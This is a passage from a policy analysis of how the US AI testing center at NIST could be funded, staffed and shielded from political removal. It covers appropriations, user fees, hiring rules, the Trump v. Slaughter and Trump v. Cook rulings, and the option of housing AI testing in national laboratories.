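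| Federation of American Scientists, mid-2025 | $10 million, appropriation only | Roughly 10 times | About $100 million |

A British budget of about $85 million would fit both 2026 estimates. The 2025 figure is older and harder to check, because the only British sum listed in the proposal is £100 million (about $125 million) of initial funding, and the proposal doesn't specify how many years that covered. Eight times is therefore the better comparison of regular budgets, and six times is closer to what the two offices could spend in 2026. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center. If so, the institute has up to twice as much money per employee, so the American experts probably have less computing power as well as fewer colleagues.

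### Making an appropriation harder to undo

Annual appropriations have protected the center fairly well so far, although they look like the obvious weak point. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that Congress mostly ignored the deep cuts Trump proposed for science agencies in fiscal 2026. The law passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reported that the White House asked for $993 million less for NIST in fiscal 2027. That is more than half of the agency's $1.85 billion budget for fiscal 2026.

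It is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement at a hearing in July that the center needed more resources. At the same hearing, he said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The center would then have to grow while NIST's other laboratories shrank, and NIST's leaders would have good reason to use any flexibility in the wording to help those laboratories. The institute started under similar conditions. Congress gave it its first $10 million in a year when it cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%.

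Congress hadn't passed any regular spending bill when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that funds military construction until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level. Stopgap laws usually fund civilian agencies at about the previous year's level too, and forbid them to start new programs. An office whose tests go out of date within months falls behind when its budget stays the same.

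The Federation of American Scientists recommends a multi-year appropriation with a separate line for the center. "Multi-year" can mean that the money stays available for longer, which is common in the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, would give the export-control bureau $94 million with no deadline for spending it. Congress has usually set no deadline for NIST's main research account either, so longer availability would add little for the center.

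"Multi-year" can also mean that Congress approves money now for future years, as it does for veterans' medical care. If Congress provided $20 million in advance for each fiscal year from 2028 to 2030, the center would have money for 20 months after the January 2029 inauguration without another vote. It could also sign longer contracts for computing and secure buildings. Appropriators generally dislike such commitments because they reduce Congress's yearly control over spending. A later Congress could still cancel the money, but it would have to pass a law to do so. Today, opponents can end the center's funding by leaving it out of the next appropriations law.

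The president can also try to cancel money Congress has already provided, which is called rescission. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he sends Congress a request and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress hasn't agreed by then, he has to release it. The Senate can approve such a request with a simple majority, and Congress cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting this way in July 2025. The next month, Trump asked to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Government Accountability Office considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of the money while a lawsuit continued.

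That tactic only works on money with an expiry date, so the long life of NIST's research money helps protect it. NIST could also withhold the center's funds less visibly by spending less than the $10 million maximum, which may not require a request to Congress. The fiscal 2026 law has some safeguards. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies must submit spending plans within 45 days, get the committees' approval before reducing a listed program, and give 45 days' notice of layoffs. These rules would probably catch an open transfer of the center's money, but they are less likely to catch slow hiring, especially when the instruction is to spend "up to" $10 million.

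### Fees, independent funding and donations

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. An application for a new drug with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover well over half the cost of reviewing medicines for people. In return, the FDA promises to meet review deadlines that it negotiates with the industry. By law, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level.

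If the five developers that work with the center split a $20 million budget equally, each would pay $4 million a year, about what the FDA charges for one drug application. They could easily afford it, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried. But companies can release an AI model without contacting the center, whereas they can't sell a new drug without FDA approval. A fee for voluntary testing would give them a reason to skip the test, and if one of the five withdrew, the center would lose a fifth of its income. The center might therefore hesitate to publish a result that could drive a company away.

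Fees would therefore work better alongside a legal duty, such as the independent audits in the Great American AI Act draft. Even then, they wouldn't prevent political interference. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, most recently through September 2027, and annual spending laws control their use. The fees also didn't stop the health department from announcing in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said it would spare the reviewers.

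The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and lenders, has stronger financial independence on paper. Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal limit, so it doesn't need an annual appropriation. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that public money requires an appropriation by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed 7–2, holding that a law satisfies the rule if it identifies the money's source and purpose. Congress could therefore probably fund an AI testing office similarly.

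Under this system, however, the bureau's director decides how much to request. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress lowered the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. That November, the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings that the bureau could lawfully draw on. A federal judge rejected this argument in December, and Vought requested money again in January 2026.

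This kind of funding protects an office mainly from Congress, but the pressure on the US center has come mostly from the White House, while Congress has kept paying for it. If the center could draw its own money, a hostile director could decline to ask for any, and Congress could no longer use the yearly spending bill to demand explanations. A fixed, automatic transfer would keep a director from declining the money. But Congress would still have to find a source for it, and the AI industry has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve.

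Private donations are a weaker option. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a foundation supporting NIST might help if appropriations fall short, and Congress has chartered such foundations for other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health. But the most likely large donors to AI testing are AI companies and philanthropists with strong views on AI risk, and money from either would give critics an easy reason to dismiss the center's findings. The department could also refuse gifts or the conditions attached to them. A foundation would be more useful for funding fellowships and paying universities to build tests than for paying the people who judge companies' models.

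### Hiring experts and keeping them

The June draft of H.R. 9363, a U.S. House bill, would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules on appointment, job grades and pay. They could earn up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. That would help recruit people who can accept less than a company pays but not an ordinary government salary, though it wouldn't match what the leading AI developers offer their best researchers.

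These experts would also use up much of a small budget. Paying all 15 close to the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, or more than 60% of the money left for staff in the $10 million example. With $100 million, the limit of 15 would be the bigger problem, because the center could afford more than 200 other people but would have to hire them under normal rules. If Congress raises the budget substantially, it should raise the limit too.

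The special hiring power makes it easier to hire experts, but the draft doesn't make it harder to dismiss them. New federal employees are normally on probation for their first year, or two years in some types of post, and have few rights to appeal a dismissal during that time. In February 2025, when the institute was little more than a year old, the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government. Under an executive order from that April, a probationary employee's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping the person is in the public interest.

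Hiring well before an inauguration therefore protects more of the new staff. If the center grew from 23 to 47 people during 2028, about half of its staff could still be on probation at the January 2029 inauguration. If it hired the same people by the end of 2026, most would have finished probation well before then. This protection is now less certain for senior staff, because a February 2026 rule lets the president move career posts that influence policy into a category without the usual appeal rights.

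The center could also hire specialists on term appointments, which usually last between one and four years. A specialist who started a four-year term in mid-2027 could stay until mid-2031, well into the next presidency. But an administration could get rid of such specialists just by letting their terms expire, and if the center hired most of them in one year, it could lose most of them in one year too. Staggered start dates would prevent that and spread out the work of recruitment, which a small office may otherwise struggle to do while it tests models.

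Rotations bring in people who have recently built or attacked the strongest systems, experience that is hard to get elsewhere. The annual report to Congress under H.R. 9363 would cover any recommendations for temporary assignments and fellowships. But rotations can also create conflicts of interest. Federal ethics law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer with shares in a developer may have to stay out of that company's tests. In an office of 23 people who test five companies' products, a few such exclusions could leave a team without its best specialist. Critics can also question the loyalty of anyone who recently worked for a developer, as they did with Burns, who reportedly lost the directorship because of his past job at Anthropic.

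### Tours of duty or a permanent core

Kratsios wants the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and there is some evidence that the government can find them. The US Tech Force, a federal program that offers technologists temporary appointments, has hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Many researchers who wouldn't leave industry permanently might well spend two years in government. They would also know current methods, whereas permanent employees can lose touch with a field that changes this quickly.

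But short stays waste time. Suppose a new tester needs six months to get a security clearance and learn the center's tools. If all 23 employees stayed for two years, about 12 would leave each year, and around six would be in their first six months at any given time. If they stayed for six years, about four would leave each year, and only about two would be that new. With two-year stays, an administration could also halve the staff in a year just by freezing hiring.

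The experience of the cybersecurity agency CISA suggests that replacing staff takes much longer than losing them. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, the homeland security secretary said in June 2026 that the agency probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. By September, about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearances. In late November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. Even if they all arrive, many will be new to the agency. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has warned that public attacks on CISA will make it hard to rehire former staff.

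Good records can reduce the damage when people leave. The center could keep the code for its tests, the raw results, notes on failed methods and a history of its dealings with each developer in a form that a successor can use. It can also store copies with other organizations, where they would survive even if the center closed. In March 2026 the center agreed to share evaluation tools and guidance with the General Services Administration (GSA) and to help write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, according to GSA. It also has an agreement to share research and model testing with the British institute.

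Records can't preserve everything, though. The center can't circulate classified results or companies' secrets freely, and if it published its test questions, developers could train their models on the answers. The center also needs people who know how to build the next test. Much of that skill is judgment, such as recognizing when a model failed a task because the test was badly designed rather than because the model lacked the ability.

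There is therefore a strong case for a permanent core, but the center could keep tours of duty too. Career staff could run the testing systems and secure computers, maintain the records, train newcomers and manage relations with developers. Visiting specialists could design new tests and attack the latest models. If the center used all 15 special posts for visitors, the $10 million budget in the example would pay for only about eight career posts, so two or three resignations could end a whole line of work. A $20 million budget would pay for about 32 career posts.

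## Can Congress still create a director the president cannot dismiss?

Even a well-protected core of career staff would work for a director whom the White House can replace within days, as it replaced Collin Burns in April 2026. For about 90 years, Congress addressed this problem by giving the heads of some agencies fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that this limit on dismissal, called for-cause removal protection, was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling almost certainly prevents Congress from protecting the head of any AI agency that can license or punish companies. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an office that only tests models, but the case for protecting the US center's director would be weak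 as long as the center belongs to the Commerce Department.

### The traditional design

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve has a similar design with longer terms. Its board has seven members who serve staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

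The length of the terms determines how fast a president can take over a board without dismissing anyone. One Federal Reserve term ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to run out fills two of the seven seats in four years. At the FTC he fills about three of the five, a majority. He also chooses the FTC's chair, so the commission's priorities shifted from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from dismissal.

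H.R. 9363 would give the US center a single director instead of a board. Protecting a single director from dismissal was already difficult, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A board was then the main option left for an agency with power over companies, and the June 2026 ruling removed that option.

### A fixed term without removal protection

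A term sets the date when an official must leave or be reappointed, but it doesn't prevent an earlier dismissal. Erika McEntarfer became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2024 for a four-year term. Trump dismissed her on 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, which he called rigged without offering evidence. She had almost two and a half years left. The law gives the commissioner four years "unless sooner removed", so the dismissal didn't violate her term.

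FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. A long term can still help a director stay on under a new president. Trump appointed Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, and Joe Biden kept him throughout his presidency. Wray resigned in January 2025, after Trump had announced a replacement. Because a long term makes staying on the normal outcome, a new president has to end it openly and take the criticism, which deters only presidents who mind being criticized.

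The Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) leaves Congress free to give a director a fixed term that the president can end early. In a footnote, Chief Justice John Roberts recalled that James Madison proposed such a term for the comptroller of the Treasury in 1789.

Congress could therefore add a six-year term to H.R. 9363, but the term would run past the bill's expiry date. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the secretary appointed a director three months later, the term would end in March 2033, 15 months after the law expired.

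### What the Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC had two Republican and three Democratic commissioners when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He named a new chair, and the old one resigned, leaving the commission evenly split. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Without accusing them of neglect or misconduct, he told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the authority to remove them.

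Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and an appeals court refused to suspend that judgment. The Supreme Court suspended it, took the case early and ruled against her six to three.

Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone, so officers act for him and use his power. Roberts argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what those officers do only if he can remove the ones he no longer trusts. He also cited the first Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the new departments and worded the laws on the assumption that the president already had that power.

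In 1926, the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, on the theory that they exercised "no part of the executive power" and mainly assisted Congress and the courts. Congress then set up dozens of agencies on the same pattern. From the 1980s on, the Court increasingly doubted that theory. It conceded in 1988 that the FTC's powers had been partly executive even in 1935, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 exception to new kinds of agency.

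The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues them in federal court. In the majority opinion in *Slaughter*, Roberts called all three executive powers and concluded that the president must control the people who use them. He kept one part of *Humphrey's*, the observation that an agency with no executive power need not fall under this rule. He wrote that the Court overruled whatever else was left of the decision, if anything.

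Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal. She argued that this leaves the choice to Congress and the president, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions. She agreed that accountability to the president is valuable, but said that continuity and impartiality are constitutional values too, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. The two sides disagree mainly on this last point, because the majority held that the removal power already belongs to the president and so isn't something Congress can balance against other values.

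The dissent is more convincing on how losing removal protection affects the rest of the design. A president can then cut short any term and defeat a rule on party balance by dismissing the other party's members. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. Trump had written to her in August 2025 that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and declared her removed. Five justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

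The decision rests partly on procedure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court held that Cook was entitled at least to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post, and that a president's wish for a more agreeable governor isn't enough. But the Court didn't fully define "cause", and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out that Trump could try again.

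The other part concerns history. The founding generation set up the First Bank of the United States, and a later Congress set up the Second, both in a way that kept presidents from fully controlling them. Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition, which he said reflected a belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own policy researchers, interprets the decision as holding that the governors' protection from dismissal is constitutional.

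Like a central bank's decisions, AI test results lose much of their value once people suspect that politicians have influenced them, so one could make a similar case for protecting AI testing. But the Court's exception depends on an institution's history as well as its usefulness, and AI testing does not have the right history. NIST has been part of the executive branch since Congress founded its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, within the Treasury Department in 1901. Congress moved the bureau two years later to the department that became Commerce.

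### Does an office that only tests models use executive power?

Supporters of an independent testing office can find some support in *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". He declined to define the outer limits of executive power and noted that not every office Congress creates has it. He also cited a 1976 decision that contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

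The center in H.R. 9363 seems to fit, because it does not appear to execute the law against anyone. It could neither regulate companies nor make them submit to tests. If it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could still release the model.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the center mostly helps the executive branch, whereas the 1976 decision treated investigating and informing as help for Congress. The center develops tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and its director reports to the commerce secretary through NIST. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". He listed the Commerce Department among the bodies that Congress could "commandeer" if Slaughter's argument succeeded.

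The closest existing parallel, the Chemical Safety Board, is also discouraging. It investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations that companies are free to ignore. In her dissent, Sotomayor listed it among the commissions likely to become purely executive agencies after the ruling. A dissent can't settle the point, and dissenters have a reason to describe a ruling broadly, but others read it broadly too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

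The opposing argument is probably stronger for the center in its current form. Testing may not exercise power over companies, but the center would still sign agreements, spend public money and handle secrets on behalf of a department that the president runs. A lawyer defending a protected director would have to convince the Supreme Court that none of these functions is executive, and the Court has spent decades classifying more functions as executive.

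Congress might do better to put a testing office in the legislative branch. Gibson Dunn lists legislative agencies among the possible exceptions to the ruling. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has a 15-year term, and the law gives the president no power to dismiss him. A similar office could test models under voluntary agreements and report to Congress. But it would depend on the executive branch for much of its classified information. It also couldn't take over enforcement later, because the Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive functions to an official whom Congress can remove. There is also dispute over which offices belong to the legislative branch. In May 2025, Trump dismissed the librarian of Congress with more than a year of her ten-year term remaining.

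### If the commerce secretary appoints the director

*Slaughter* concerned principal officers, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The center's director would probably be an inferior officer, an official with limited authority who works under a higher officer and whom a department head may appoint. The Court has twice upheld protections against dismissal for inferior officers, in 1886 for a naval cadet engineer and in 1988 for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials.

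The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling doesn't explicitly address inferior officers but may have cast doubt on those two decisions. It also leaves open whether the president could personally dismiss someone appointed by a department head.

It is unclear whether the ruling extends to inferior officers, whose appointment Congress can assign to someone other than the president. Roberts approvingly quoted the 19th-century justice Joseph Story, who said that Congress could not restrict the president's removal power, but limited this to offices that Congress couldn't let someone else fill. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also described the ruling as one about principal officers. But Roberts also quoted Madison on a chain of dependence that runs from the president down to "the lowest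 officers". Sotomayor saw little in the majority's logic that would limit it to principal officers, and reported that the government's lawyer hadn't denied this at the hearing.

If the exception survives, it will probably be narrow. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had reserved it for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. The director in H.R. 9363 would run a center, negotiate agreements and have a seat in interagency processes on AI policy. That seat is the bill's best defense against the center being bypassed, but it would make the director look more like a policymaker and so harder to protect from dismissal.

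Congress could leave the director dismissible and instead protect a chief evaluator from dismissal without cause. The evaluator would choose the test methods, sign the results and have no role in policy. The secretary and the head of NIST would remain dismissible at will, so the arrangement would avoid the two layers of protection that the Court rejected in 2010. It would also protect testing, the part of the center's work that most needs protection. A president could still order the secretary to find a cause for dismissing the evaluator, and dismiss the secretary for refusing, but that takes longer and attracts more attention than asking the evaluator to resign.

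### More power means less protection

The auditor licensing and incident reports in the draft Great American AI Act would give companies a reason to want the center staffed, but they would also remove most of the director's claim to independence. Roberts used decisions against private parties to identify executive power, and refusing someone a license is such a decision. If the director could also order a company to delay a model, hardly any argument for independence would remain.

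Congress therefore can't expect to have an AI regulator with both legal force and a head protected from dismissal, but it could separate testing from enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would give licensing to a new under secretary. Its sponsors may not have intended this, but the change would leave the center with a better claim to be a neutral tester. That claim would be weaker if the under secretary suspended models based on the center's reports, because a court could reasonably treat the tests as the first stage of enforcement.

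Congress also takes a risk if it grants powers in the belief that a protected official will use them. When the Court has found a removal clause invalid, it has usually struck out the clause and left the rest of the law in force, so the agency keeps its powers and the president gains control of them. Gorsuch warned that Congress may then need a two-thirds majority to take those powers back, since a president would probably veto the attempt. A bill that relies on an independent AI regulator should therefore specify what happens if a court strikes down the regulator's protection from removal. For example, it could end the regulator's power to suspend models but keep its power to test them.

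### What Congress can still require

Other rules can make dismissal slower, more visible or less rewarding. The Burns case is a useful test, though accounts of it differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that he started work on a Monday and left that Thursday under White House pressure. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that he was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. If he hadn't formally taken office, no protection for directors would have covered him.

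| Requirement | Can Congress still impose it? | What it would have done for Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Yes, if the president can end it early | Nothing, except make the early exit more obvious |
| Dismissal only for cause | Doubtful for this director | Given him grounds to refuse to resign, and to sue |
| Qualifications | Yes, within limits | Not kept him, but narrowed the choice of successor |
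| Senate confirmation | Yes | Probably exposed the objection before he started, but given no protection afterwards |
| Notice and reasons for dismissal | Reasons probably, a waiting period less certainly | With 30 days' notice, kept him until late May, unless he resigned |
| Limits on acting heads | Yes | Nothing, because Fall soon took over |
| Board with a quorum | Yes | Left colleagues in charge, but his own seat no safer |
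| Supermajority votes | Yes | Nothing |

Qualification requirements offer the least protection. Congress can require technical experience, but it can't write the requirements so narrowly that it effectively picks the person. Excluding anyone who had recently worked for an AI developer, to prevent conflicts of interest, could also do harm. That rule would have barred Burns, along with many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

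Senate confirmation does more to control who comes next than to protect the person in office. McEntarfer was dismissed even though the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. But the White House withdrew its first choice to replace her, the economist E. J. Antoni, within two months, amid doubts among Republican senators. The Congressional Research Service confirms that Congress can also require confirmation for inferior officers. The drawback for the center is that a nomination could easily add months to filling the director's post, which has been empty since July even though the secretary can fill it without the Senate.

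A requirement to give notice and reasons protects officials only if it is enforced. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but didn't reinstate those who sued, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them a month later. Since *Slaughter*, an administration could also argue that a required notice period limits the president's power to remove people at will. Cook won her right to notice under a law that allows removal only for cause, so her case offers little help to officials without that protection.

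Requiring an explanation after a director leaves is easier to defend, and it would have been useful twice in 2026. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The department had confirmed only that Fall resigned. Congress could require the secretary to report within 30 days why any director left and whether anyone had asked for the resignation. Covering resignations matters because officials could avoid a rule limited to dismissals by asking directors to resign.

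Limits on acting heads would address what happened after Fall left. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows an acting official to serve for 210 days, but it covers only posts that require Senate confirmation, so Arvind Raman, who has run the center since July alongside his job as NIST director, faces no deadline. Even if the Act applied, the 210 days wouldn't run out until mid-February 2027, and administrations of both parties have avoided such limits by delegating an absent official's duties to someone else. A law naming a career deputy as the automatic stand-in would be more useful. The center would then have a full-time head who knows the work, and the White House would gain less from leaving the post empty.

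The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes as ways to limit a president's control of commissions, but both require a board. A quorum rule stops a board from acting when too few members are present, and on a board divided between the parties, a supermajority rule can mean that nothing passes without a vote from the minority. These rules restrain a regulator, whose opponents mostly fear what it might do, but they could help the opponents of a testing office, who are usually content if it does nothing. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year and couldn't decide cases. A president could use dismissals to stop an AI testing board from acting, without abolishing it or cutting its budget.

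If Congress wants a board anyway, it should let career staff keep testing when seats are empty, and require a vote to stop an evaluation rather than to start one. Dismissing members would then make evaluations harder to stop.

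## Would national laboratories or federally funded research centers be safer?

The president can push out the US center's director because the director works for the government. Most scientists at America's national laboratories work instead for the university, nonprofit or company that runs their laboratory under government sponsorship. Some lawmakers and researchers want to use this arrangement for AI testing, either by giving the laboratories part of the work or by moving the whole center to the Energy Department.

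National laboratories or federally funded research centers would probably protect individual scientists better than the civil service does, but they would do less to protect the institution's mission, money and freedom to publish. In December 2025, the White House announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which had been a federally funded research center since 1960.

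### Sponsors, operators and staff

An outside organisation runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under a long-term agreement with a government agency, its sponsor. The model goes back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists whom it couldn't easily hire under its own rules. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress, that many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to the outside organisations' employees. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a government statistical report.

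Sixteen of the 41 federally funded research centers are Energy Department laboratories, which are large sites with supercomputers, experimental facilities and, at some, guarded buildings for weapons work. The department keeps a field office at each one to supervise daily operations. It runs a seventeenth laboratory itself, with federal employees. MITRE and RAND, two nonprofits that each run several centers, mainly supply people. MITRE's engineers help agencies design and test complicated systems, and RAND's analysts study policy and strategy.

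The centers vary enormously in size, as Gallo's figures show:

| Center | Sponsor | Operator | Federal R&D spending, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Energy Department | Triad National Security | $3,918 million |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Energy Department | UT-Battelle | $2,091 million |
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | MITRE | $1,432 million |
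| National Center for Atmospheric Research | National Science Foundation | University Corporation for Atmospheric Research | $177 million |
| Project Air Force | Defense Department | RAND | $48 million |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | MITRE | $24 million |

NIST already sponsors a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for cybersecurity, and its funding is more than twice the AI center's $10 million appropriation. NIST could give the cybersecurity center some tests of AI models' hacking abilities, but tests related to biological or chemical weapons probably wouldn't fit there.

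The Energy Department often invites rival bids when it is unhappy with an operator, whereas the Defense Department has tended to renew contracts without competition. RAND, for example, has run Project Air Force since 1946. Rival bids threaten the operator more than the scientists, who normally keep working in the same building for the new operator. After safety problems at Los Alamos, the Energy Department chose a new operator in 2018, but the University of California was a partner in both the old and new operators.

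### What a sponsoring agreement guarantees

The rules for FFRDCs are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the executive branch's purchasing rules. The council in charge of the regulation has rewritten the FFRDC rules in *FAR Overhaul*, and GSA has ordered its purchasing staff to follow the new text instead of the codified one. The sponsor and the center must have a written agreement that states the center's purpose, how the two sides would end the relationship, and whether the center may work for anyone else. The agreement can last up to five years, with renewals of up to five years each.

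Before every renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center is still objective, independent and well managed. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning interests of its own that could bias its work, and must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

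A five-year agreement signed in December 2028 would outlast the presidential term that begins the next month. But it would guarantee only the center's relationship with its sponsoring agency, not its budget. Under the rules, the agency need only maintain "reasonable continuity" of support, consistent with its needs. If the agency decides that it no longer needs the center, it can phase the center out or look for another agency to take it over.

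The rules on changing a center's mission are more useful. Unless a law requires the change, a sponsor that wants to alter an FFRDC's "basic purpose and mission" must publish its intention at least 90 days before the contract action, ask for comments and notify the White House science office. When Howard Lutnick changed the US center's mission in June 2025, he needed only to issue a press release. Under the FFRDC rules, he might have had to wait three months and receive objections, though he could then have gone ahead. He might also have argued that no notice was necessary because testing was still the center's basic purpose.

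But the executive branch wrote these rules without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could weaken them the same way.

### The AI testing they already do

The Energy Department's laboratories have an advantage in testing AI models for nuclear risks, because a tester needs to know secret facts to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its Claude models in a classified setting. Six months later, a memorandum from President Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary tests of commercial models and gave the NNSA the lead on nuclear and radiological risks.

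Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the classified tests, but in August 2025 it announced a classifier that it had built with the NNSA and the laboratories. The program sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. On artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous nuclear questions and didn't flag any harmless ones, but real conversations are likely to be messier. The project began under Biden and continued under Trump. That is some evidence of durability, although the US center's own testing also continued after the change of president.

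Other laboratories work on different parts of the problem. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers could fool or tamper with AI systems. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint evaluation of how models that handle text, images and speech could assist people with laboratory biology. That November, the AI Safety Institute brought ten Department of Energy laboratories into its national-security testing taskforce. So the US center can already use the laboratories' expertise without moving into one of them.

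MITRE and RAND publish more openly. In February 2025 MITRE researchers released OCCULT, a method for testing whether language models could help carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, correctly answered more than 90% of its multiple-choice questions on offensive hacking, though these tested knowledge rather than the ability to break into a network. RAND reported in January 2024 that teams planning a simulated biological attack produced plans that were no more viable with a language model than with the internet alone. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but both studies show that an outside organisation can publish findings under its own name.

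### Shared testbeds and a bigger center

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill on the center, would give the laboratories a formal role while leaving the center at NIST. Within a year, the head of NIST and the energy secretary would have to set up a joint program of testbeds, which are facilities for running repeatable tests, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. The program would have to prioritize finding security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds at the national laboratories where necessary. The risks listed in the bill include autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

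The sponsors give mostly economic reasons. Maria Cantwell says in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) that the testbeds, center and prize competitions would together speed up progress and help companies and consumers use AI safely. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar program, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That program would involve the same three agencies and bring public and private laboratories together to evaluate AI systems.

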